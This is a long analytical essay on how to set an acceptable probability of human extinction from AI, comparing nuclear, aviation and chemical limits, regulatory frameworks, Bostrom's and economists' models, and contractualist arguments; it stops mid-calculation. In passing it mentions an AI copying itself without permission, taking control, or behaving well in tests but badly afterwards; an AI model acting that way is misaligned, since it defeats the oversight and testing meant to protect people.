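Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction. Whitworth quotes his argument in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell says that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

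Russell starts from the risk of a nuclear meltdown that society supposedly accepts, then lowers it because extinction would be worse. His starting figure is much stricter than actual nuclear standards, and he lowers it by much less than the difference in deaths would suggest.

### The meltdown figure

The NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year, is 1,000 times higher than Russell's figure. A country with 100 reactors exactly at that benchmark could expect one such accident per century, compared with one every 100,000 years at Russell's figure.

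Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell gave a different number in a talk in Munich, where he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year. Britain's figure of one in a million a year is for one person's risk of death, so a reactor can meet it even if a meltdown is much more likely than that.

### From a meltdown to extinction

Russell's limit for extinction is 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown figure. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, this treats a meltdown as an accident that kills between 80 million and 800 million people:

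8 billion ÷ 100 = 80 million

8 billion ÷ 10 = 800 million

No reactor accident has come close to that. The table shows how much the result changes if a meltdown kills 1,000 people, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Accepted risk of a meltdown, per year | Extinction limit if 10 to 100 times stricter | Extinction limit in proportion to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (Russell, interview) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
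| 10⁻⁶ (Russell, Munich) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁴ (NRC benchmark) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻¹¹ |

Russell's two departures from nuclear practice partly cancel out. Correcting only the starting figure would permit an extinction risk as high as 1 in 100,000 a year, while also scaling by deaths would permit only about 1 in 80 billion. The nuclear comparison therefore doesn't support Russell's range over any other.

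The risk from asteroids is a better basis for the limit. According to Koch, Russell compared an extinction risk of one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid, and Russell's range matches the estimate behind the "asteroid test" for colliders. But Kent's objection to adding avoidable dangers to unavoidable ones applies here too.

Russell has also defended the number as a claim about public opinion. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". That may be true, but comparisons with reactors and asteroids are not evidence of what people would accept if asked.

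The exact limit makes little difference to Russell's conclusion. Even the superforecasters' estimate, about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year if spread evenly to 2100, is 5,000 to 50,000 times the proposed limits. Russell's own multiples are larger but inconsistent. His figure of "100,000 to a million times" implies an AI risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly a 10% risk spread over a century. In Munich he gave a multiple of ten million, which equals a total risk of 10% divided by an annual limit of one in 100 million.

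### Zero risk and red lines

In January 2026, Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be "zero". Nobody could prove that a powerful AI system carries no risk, so a literal limit of zero would amount to a ban on such systems.

Russell also explains in the interview why he doesn't rely on a number alone. "Safe" is easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but a general-purpose AI system can do harm in too many ways to list. He therefore proposes "behavioral red lines", things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

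A regulator could detect violations of these rules far more easily than it could verify a one-in-a-billion risk. But Russell also says that rules are effective only if obeying them guarantees an acceptable level of risk, and these examples don't guarantee that by themselves. An AI system that never copied itself or impersonated anyone might still find another way to take control.

Others have suggested much higher limits than Russell's. Fortune (2025) quotes a prominent AI researcher who considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested accepting up to 2% in return for AI's benefits.

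### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares two ways to decide whether an AI model meets a limit. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under a capability threshold, the company has to add safety measures once a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

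Testers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the chance that it will cause a disaster. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a risk threshold first and using it to work out the capability threshold.

Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts estimate a 1-in-10 chance each year that a group tries to use the model for an attack, and a 1-in-10 chance that it gets past the safeguards. The most the model may then add to the group's chance of success is:

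10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻³

The capability threshold is the level of skill at which the model would add 1 in 1,000 to the group's chance of success. If better safeguards failed once in 100 attempts, the company could release a model that added 1 in 100 to that chance. These inputs are invented, and analysts would have trouble estimating any of the real values.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because AI risks are hard to estimate. AI has caused few disasters to learn from, researchers poorly understand why models fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict rule based on such estimates could block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. A company that exceeds the threshold could instead have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release.

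Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too lax, if the company distrusts the estimate or expects large benefits. One of their main arguments for risk thresholds is that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Letting the company overrule the limit weakens this argument, because the company could still make that decision.

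A binding limit creates a temptation to produce a low estimate of the risk. One proposed remedy is to divide the estimate among several people. One assessor might judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that neither can easily steer the final number.

### Choosing the level

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied each other's limits. This has produced some agreement on a limit for one person's risk of death, around one in a million a year, but not on a limit for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. That probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any number in between.

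The alternative is to derive a limit from costs and benefits, which requires several value judgements. Regulators must decide how much danger the benefits justify. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with benefit measured by airlines' revenue. The same method would undervalue AI if its main benefits are scientific discoveries that bring little income to the company developing it. Regulators must also decide whether to loosen the limit when safety measures are expensive. Britain's upper limit stays the same regardless of their cost.

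A regulator also has to decide whether approving an unsafe model is worse than blocking a safe one, since a stricter limit will stop more of both. A safe model that was blocked can be released later, but if the harm is extinction, approving an unsafe one could be impossible to correct. This favours a strict limit, though people may die during the delay because they needed a treatment the model would have discovered.

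The limit also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If an AI regulator set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each would have to be stricter than a limit for all three together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that companies usually judge each danger separately and say little about the total.

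In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity argue that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and that companies should stop well before they reach one. For a model whose weights anyone can download, for example, they suggest setting the threshold for dangerous skills about halfway to the level of a human expert. The developer can't recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

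Raman and colleagues call for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds without waiting for better data. But their recommended thresholds describe capabilities, and they leave the numbers blank in their templates for adding probabilities. One template refers to "a corresponding z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". They leave *z* for governments to decide with the public and outside experts, because they think industry should not set the limits alone.

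### Marginal risk

Many AI companies measure marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some comparison case. This is the incremental risk that regulators in other fields use, but AI companies disagree about which comparison to make. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some compare a new model with human performance or with the world at an earlier date, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

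If the comparison is with the latest model on the market, the total risk can keep rising while every company stays within its limit. Suppose a company may release a model that adds up to 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk from the models already available. After 50 releases at the limit, the annual risk has increased by:

50 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.005, or 1 in 200

When each AI model is judged against those already released, risk can rise gradually without any single step seeming large. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope, particularly for downloadable models, because each release permanently raises the level of risk against which the next one is judged. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before general-purpose AI, would reveal the increase.

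Marginal risk makes the most sense when AI worsens an existing danger. Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, so it is reasonable to ask how much a model helps them. A takeover by AI has no such baseline, and Koessler and colleagues would generally apply the threshold to the whole risk. They also see a problem with taking rivals' expected behavior into account, because if each company assumes that its competitors will act recklessly, its own recklessness appears to add little risk.

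### What developers have to do now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a voluntary promise to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. Each company can choose the kind of threshold it uses, so it can keep the promise by listing dangerous capabilities without giving a probability. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would identify thresholds themselves.

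The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it legally requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Koessler and colleagues consider such a compute threshold useful only as a first filter, because the amount of computing is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice. The code requires them to set criteria for an acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks often have no such margin. Developers may express their risk estimates as a range of percentages or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The code sets no maximum acceptable probability of mass death.

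California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

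Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that company frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds. Some companies stop a release if the model reaches a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of levels that require increasingly strong protections. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by a model's capabilities.

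*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, the main American guidelines and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI all require developers or governments to manage risk, but none gives a number for acceptable risk. The paper proposes that a public authority set a maximum failure probability for each use of AI, as in aviation, and that developers then test against it. Its method estimates how often a system will fail by making many small random changes to the system's inputs and measuring the results.

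Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which has a clear task and can fail safely in a test. Extinction is a different matter. Even for an ordinary failure, showing by direct trials that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million trials without a single failure:

3 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸

Nobody can run even one trial in which failure means extinction. The method also covers only random errors, so it would miss an AI system that behaved well in tests but badly afterwards.

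### Who sets the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that the lack of a numerical limit for AI is a political failure. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established engineering methods with vaguer ones that keep the familiar names.

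Khlaaf and West's clearest example is the safety case. In industries such as nuclear power, this is a documented argument that a system meets an existing limit for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and West point out that Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help choose the target. A company that does this can appear to follow nuclear practice without having to meet a limit set by anyone outside the company.

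Khlaaf and West also reject general tests of capability. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its type, and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and West argue that a model's score on puzzles likewise can't show that it is safe to use for selecting military targets. They want every military AI system to meet the limits that already apply to other equipment with the same function.

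Khlaaf and West draw on Starr, who held that in a democracy experts should calculate risks and elected governments should decide which to accept. But the best-known limits were set less democratically than this. The FDA's chief lawyer suggested its limit of one in a million, and aviation's limit of one in a billion rests partly on a guess. Starr's figures for reactors, which Khlaaf and West cite as an established limit, were only a proposal. Still, the FDA had to publish its number for comment and answer to Congress and the courts, while an AI company that chooses its own threshold faces much less outside control.

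Khlaaf and West's most contentious claim is that talk of existential risk has helped to weaken safety standards. They argue that it directs attention to speculative future abilities and, together with talk of an arms race with China, makes military adoption of AI seem urgent. As evidence, they describe a U.S. Defense Department task force meant to develop ways to evaluate AI for military use. The task force concentrated on general capabilities, and the department then replaced it with a unit for "rapid" experiments. This shows that the department chose an approach Khlaaf and West consider inadequate, but not that fear of extinction was the reason.

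Russell is a counterexample, since fear of extinction leads him to demand stricter standards. At a summit in New Delhi covered in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Like Khlaaf and West, Russell wants public authorities to choose the limits and developers to prove that they meet them. They disagree about what a developer could prove. Khlaaf and West argue that engineers can assess safety only for a defined use, but a limit on extinction would have to cover every use of a general-purpose model, including uses its developer never intended.

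## Whether expected benefits can justify a much higher risk

Patients accept far larger risks from surgery than regulators allow in food or air, because the patients also stand to benefit. The FDA set a risk limit of one in a million for traces of livestock drugs, which don't benefit the person eating the meat. A technology that might cure most diseases and slow ageing is more like surgery, since the people exposed to its risks could also benefit from it.

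One in a million is extremely strict for anything that lengthens life. Someone with 40 years left who takes a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death loses, on average:

40 years × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 21 minutes

If the technology adds more than 21 minutes to that person's life on average, refusing it lowers their life expectancy. Even a 5% risk breaks even if the survivors live 42.1 years instead of 40:

0.95 × 42.1 ≈ 40

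So two or three extra years of life for everyone would be enough to justify accepting a high risk, even without immortality. This assumes that life expectancy is all that matters and that there is no safer way to gain those years.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the largest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept for what AI might bring. The name refers to the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%, in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

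Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast, so Aaronson then gave an actual forecast. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays such a part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. On balance, he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

In Aaronson's post, rescue from other dangers is a reason to continue AI research, while the Faust parameter expresses how much he values knowledge. Häggström conflates the two, giving rescue as Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk. The rescue argument also depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. Aaronson thought an existential catastrophe this century was much more than 2% likely even before AI. By the superforecasters' medians, the chance of extinction from other causes by 2100 is only 0.62%, so even an AI that removed all of that danger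 would not make up for a 2% risk of its own.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction by AI a serious subject, now defends risks far above 2%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone now living will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous heart operation when the disease would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

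His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year:

1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, building superintelligence raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

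If success added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%:

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* < 33%

This arithmetic treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. By the same rule, a coin toss that either doubles your remaining life or kills you on the spot is a fair bet, and Bostrom concedes that few people would take it. His later models give each additional year less weight, using estimates from health economics. That makes less difference than one might expect. Applied to the simple calculation, his middle estimate lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%:

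1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^0.74 ≈ 0.93

The calculation's omissions matter more. In comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, readers objected that people alive today also care whether humanity continues after they die. Another reader pointed out that AI could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, which might be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments already give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. Most budgets fit that description, but governments that spend little on distant generations may still care whether those generations exist.

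### What faster growth is worth

Economists have asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for greater wealth. Their answers depend on a utility function, which states how much wellbeing a person gets from a given level of consumption. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses this one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

Here *c* is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive. The number θ measures risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones sets θ at 2, which simplifies the function to ū − 1/c.

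American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption, so u(1) is 4.5 and ū is 5.5. However rich people become, a year of life can never be worth more than 5.5. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the highest risk worth taking would be:

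1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 18%

If AI instead doubled everyone's remaining years and left incomes alone, it would be:

1 − 40 ÷ 80 = 50%

Both results ignore discounting and ordinary economic growth, but they help explain a finding Jones published earlier, in 2024. Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised growth to 10% a year, and was surprised to find that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. People who are already comfortable gain much more from extra years of life than from extra money.

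Growiec and Prettner count only the money. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth under an AI that has taken over the economy, with some chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. Their utility function is similar:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

The table shows the highest extinction probability the planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year, if the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year.

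| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable extinction probability |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00115% |

(The paper's text gives 0.0028% for the third row, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which are consistent with most studies of how individuals behave. If θ is 2, growth is only 5% and the discount rate is 0.2%, the limit falls to 1.4 in a million, almost the same as the FDA's.

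That agreement is weaker than it looks because Growiec and Prettner's results fit a present level of consumption about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to survive. When θ is 2, people at this level already have 99.998% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 4.5 in Jones's model.

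Using Jones's utility function in the same comparison, with θ still at 2, gives a very different limit:

Ordinary growth: 5.5 ÷ 0.03 − 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.0175) ≈ 162

Growth of 30%: 5.5 ÷ 0.03 − 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.30) ≈ 180

Highest acceptable risk: 1 − 162 ÷ 180 = 10%

The limit rises nearly 9,000-fold without any change in risk aversion. Anyone who cites these models for or against a strict limit therefore needs to say how good they think life already is, as well as how much they dislike risk.

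The discount rate also affects whether the benefits can justify the risk. With θ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight.

### Paying to make AI safer

The value of a statistical life can also support great caution. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

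$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

This is more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. Avoiding a 5% risk would be worth $500,000, and avoiding a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $10.

These sums are only a rough guide for large risks. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small dangers, and nobody can pay six years of national output at once. Jones points out that the $100,000 buys protection for the rest of a person's life, so people could spread the cost over many years. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3%.

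Jones's model accounts for money becoming more valuable as people spend more on safety. In its main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Neither result gives any weight to future generations.

Jones's weakest assumption is that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and no data exist to check this. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the optimal spending in the model is zero.

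A society can consistently accept a 10% risk and also spend heavily to reduce it. A patient who would accept an operation with a 30% death rate if it were the only one available would still choose a surgeon whose patients die 3% of the time. Bostrom's 97% and the planner's 10% are upper limits on the risk worth taking when the only alternative is to go without AI. Similarly, Britain's ALARP duty to reduce risk applies even to risks that regulators tolerate.

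### Waiting for a safer system

Delay is another way to buy safety. Bostrom's more detailed models let people postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying of something else, so waiting makes sense only while it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. In the simplest version, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

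(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The present annual risk of death, m₀, is 0.025, and m₁ is the risk after success, about 0.0007. The speed of safety progress is *r*. If research halves the risk from AI every year, *r* is 0.693 and the result is:

(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.693) ≈ 3.4%

Starting from a 20% risk, this takes 2.6 years. About 6% of people die in the meantime, but the risk from AI falls by nearly 17 percentage points, and average life expectancy rises from 1,120 years to about 1,270.

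The best delays in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula gives the risk remaining at launch. All four cases start from a 20% risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Even if the risk falls at the fastest rate shown, people launch AI at a risk of 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. But this result depends heavily on how fast the risk would fall, which nobody knows.

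The acceptable risk depends just as much on whose survival counts. If the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, whoever is alive, the only drawback of waiting is the risk of extinction from other causes, about 0.008% a year by the superforecasters' medians. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the formula then gives a launch after 53 years, when that risk has fallen to about 0.075%. By then, on Bostrom's assumptions, nearly three-quarters of the people alive today would have died. Someone who thinks other dangers are greater would launch sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also weighs AI against background dangers, finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

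Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full release, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. He does not claim that his models are enough to decide what governments should do.

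Medicine might also offer a safer way to extend lives than superintelligence. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will slow ageing in the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer to launch superintelligence, because people could then expect to live until a safer launch. He suggests that if a 90% reduction in age-related decline were only five years away, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years. AI short of superintelligence might help achieve that reduction.

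### The old and the young

An average life expectancy hides large differences. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with ten years left should accept a much higher risk than someone with 60:

Ten years left: 20 ÷ (10 + 20) ≈ 67%

Sixty years left: 20 ÷ (60 + 20) = 25%

Launching at a 40% risk would be a good bet for the first person and a terrible one for the second. If the launch were delayed ten years, the first person would probably miss the whole benefit, while the second would probably live to enjoy it. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a government which gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more. An ex ante contractualist would ask whether each person gains from the gamble, which can't be determined from an average.

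People of the same age and health may also disagree about whether a much longer life is worth having. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess. But if he is right, a planner who launched the AI anyway would override people's wishes for the sake of their supposed interests.

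### Asking the passengers

In his 2025 paper, Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two of your closest relatives, approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model, though the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk.

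Bostrom's method gives the same answer, so the example does not refute him. A 1% risk of death shortens the life of a passenger with 40 years left by an average of almost five months, far more than five minutes. The comparison is a stronger argument against a single product release, whose benefit may be a slightly more useful assistant, than against a technology that ends ageing.

Häggström also warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's separately to each model. If every release may carry a 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them is:

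0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

Aaronson's 2% is for the total risk taken in exchange for AI's benefits. If 35 releases shared that total equally, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, and several companies releasing several models a year would soon use up the allowance.

Consent is harder to define for billions of people than for passengers in a taxi. A patient can refuse an operation. If everyone on Earth had the same right to refuse AI, one person could stop it, and the same rule would have blocked most of the large projects that made societies rich. Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense does not fit, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, who does not discuss consent, he suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

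Majority support would still leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had voted against. Refusing to build the technology would also impose a decision on people who did not agree to it, since a dying patient might gladly take odds that a healthy majority rejects. But nobody is currently asking either group. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these leaders' careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In Growiec and Prettner's table, a planner with the lowest risk aversion accepts any extinction risk short of certainty.

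## Whether the regulatory limits express a contractualist principle

Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build could appeal to limits that governments already enforce, without first having to defend a moral theory. The argument has four steps:

1. Regulators cap the risk of death that an activity may impose on any one person, however much other people gain from it.
2. Such a cap makes sense if we owe each person a justification for the dangers we expose them to, as contractualists believe.
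3. The risk that AI will kill a given person is above the cap.
4. The principle behind accepted practice therefore already condemns building AI this dangerous.

If the argument works, it applies even to people who have never heard of contractualism. An official who enforces the EPA's benzene limit but would let AI companies impose a risk 500 times higher would have to explain the difference. Step 3 depends on which estimate and limit one compares, while steps 1 and 2 depend on what regulators are doing when they set a limit.

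### The case for the first two steps

Economists can explain safety rules without mentioning what people owe each other. On their view, a reasonable person takes the precautions that a single rational actor would take if they bore both the costs and the benefits. The legal scholar Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, admits that this seems almost innocuous. But when a factory's owners save money by polluting a town, their neighbours get the cancers. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) argues that it is a mistake to treat such a decision like one person's choice about their own life.

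Keating borrows an example from Scanlon in which equipment has fallen on a television technician during a live match. The technician is in agony and will die unless someone interrupts the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If 200 million viewers would each pay ten cents to avoid the interruption, their enjoyment is worth $20 million, about twice the value American policymakers assign to a life. Comparing total costs and benefits would then favour leaving the technician to die. Keating replies that no viewer stands to lose anything comparable, and that small losses to different people do not add up to a loss as serious as a death.

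Some American laws seem to follow the same reasoning. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to a pesticide, plus an extra margin of safety for infants and children. Regulators applying this standard do not consider its cost. The EPA's concern for the maximally exposed person also seems to fit this reasoning, as does HSE's equity criterion, which gives everyone a right to some level of protection. A regulator who cared only about the total number of deaths would have little reason to single out the risk to the most exposed person.

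Keating thinks American law as a whole is divided between two moral outlooks, one of which is the weighing of costs and benefits. The Supreme Court has recently favoured that outlook. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it appeared to presume that agencies must consider costs unless a statute provides otherwise.

Keating also overstates how strict air regulation is by treating one in a million as the highest acceptable risk for the most exposed person. The EPA aims for that level but presumes that a risk a hundred times larger is acceptable.

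Keating suggests four reasons for drawing the line at one in a million. The first is that the risk is small enough to disregard. The second is that people already face much greater dangers, such as a 1-in-540 chance each year of dying of cancer. The third is that this danger is alarming enough that nobody wants to increase it. The fourth is that one in a million is a round number and so a natural one to settle on. The second reason would support a looser limit and the third a stricter one, and none of the four explains why a person could reasonably object to a risk of two in a million.

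Keating also doesn't think a risk's probability alone determines whether it is significant. Petrol tanks are probably more likely to explode on motorcycles than in cars, but Keating considers the danger more significant in a family car, because people buy family cars partly to keep their children safe. Keating would allow a serious risk for a comparably important benefit. A slightly better chatbot wouldn't be important enough, though a cure for cancer might be. So even this defence of strict limits doesn't produce a fixed cap on the risk from AI.

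### How contractualists weigh a risk

In *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, Waisman (2016) uses contractualism to defend the American rules on workplace chemicals. The method is to find the person with the strongest complaint against each possible rule, then choose the rule whose strongest complaint is weakest. Complaints from different people are not added together, so each comparison is between one person and another.

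The strength of a person's complaint depends on how much they would lose compared with the alternative, as well as on how badly off they would end up. In Waisman's example (names added), one rule gives Ann a wellbeing of 102 and Ben 103, while another gives Ann 150 and Ben 101. Ben would be the worst off under the second rule, but he could not reasonably reject it, because he would be asking Ann to give up 48 units so that he could keep two.

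For risky activities, Waisman favours the ex ante view over the ex post one and cites the philosophers Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Frick as reaching a similar conclusion. One reason is that the ex post view would forbid too much because, in James's words, "Complaints of death will always carry the day." If a large construction project will almost certainly kill one worker, someone has a complaint based on death, which is stronger than the complaint of anyone who would only have to do without a new bridge.

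The ex ante view avoids this and also accounts for what people can expect to gain from a risk. A patient has no complaint about a treatment that carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death if it removes a 1-in-100 risk, but a factory's neighbour has a serious complaint about the same 1-in-1,000 risk if it only saves the owner the price of a filter.

The choice between the ex ante and ex post views matters less for extinction than for most hazards. If eight billion people each faced a separate 5% risk of death, about 400 million would die, and on the ex post view any rule permitting this would have to be justifiable to them. But if there is a 5% chance that everyone dies together, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies, so a supporter of the ex post view would presumably discount each complaint to 5% of its full strength, as on the ex ante view. Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*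 that both views face serious problems, and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

### A limit that depends on who pays

Waisman's main example is a workplace limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. In 2006 OSHA set the limit at 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the lowest level it considered feasible. On plausible assumptions, comparing total costs and benefits favoured a limit of 10. The stricter limit cut a worker's annual risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At OSHA's value of a statistical life, this was worth:

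(1/769 − 1/1,521) × $6.8 million ≈ $4,400 per worker

The total cost was $112 million, but companies could spread it over millions of consumers, who would each pay less than $100. A worker therefore had a much stronger complaint against the looser limit than any consumer had against the stricter one.

The verdict would change if fewer people shared the cost. With only 20,000 customers, each would pay $5,600, which is more than the improvement is worth to a worker. The customers could then reasonably reject the stricter limit, even though the danger to the workers would be the same.

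The limit Waisman defends still leaves workers in considerable danger. Over a 45-year career, an annual risk of 1 in 1,521 adds up to:

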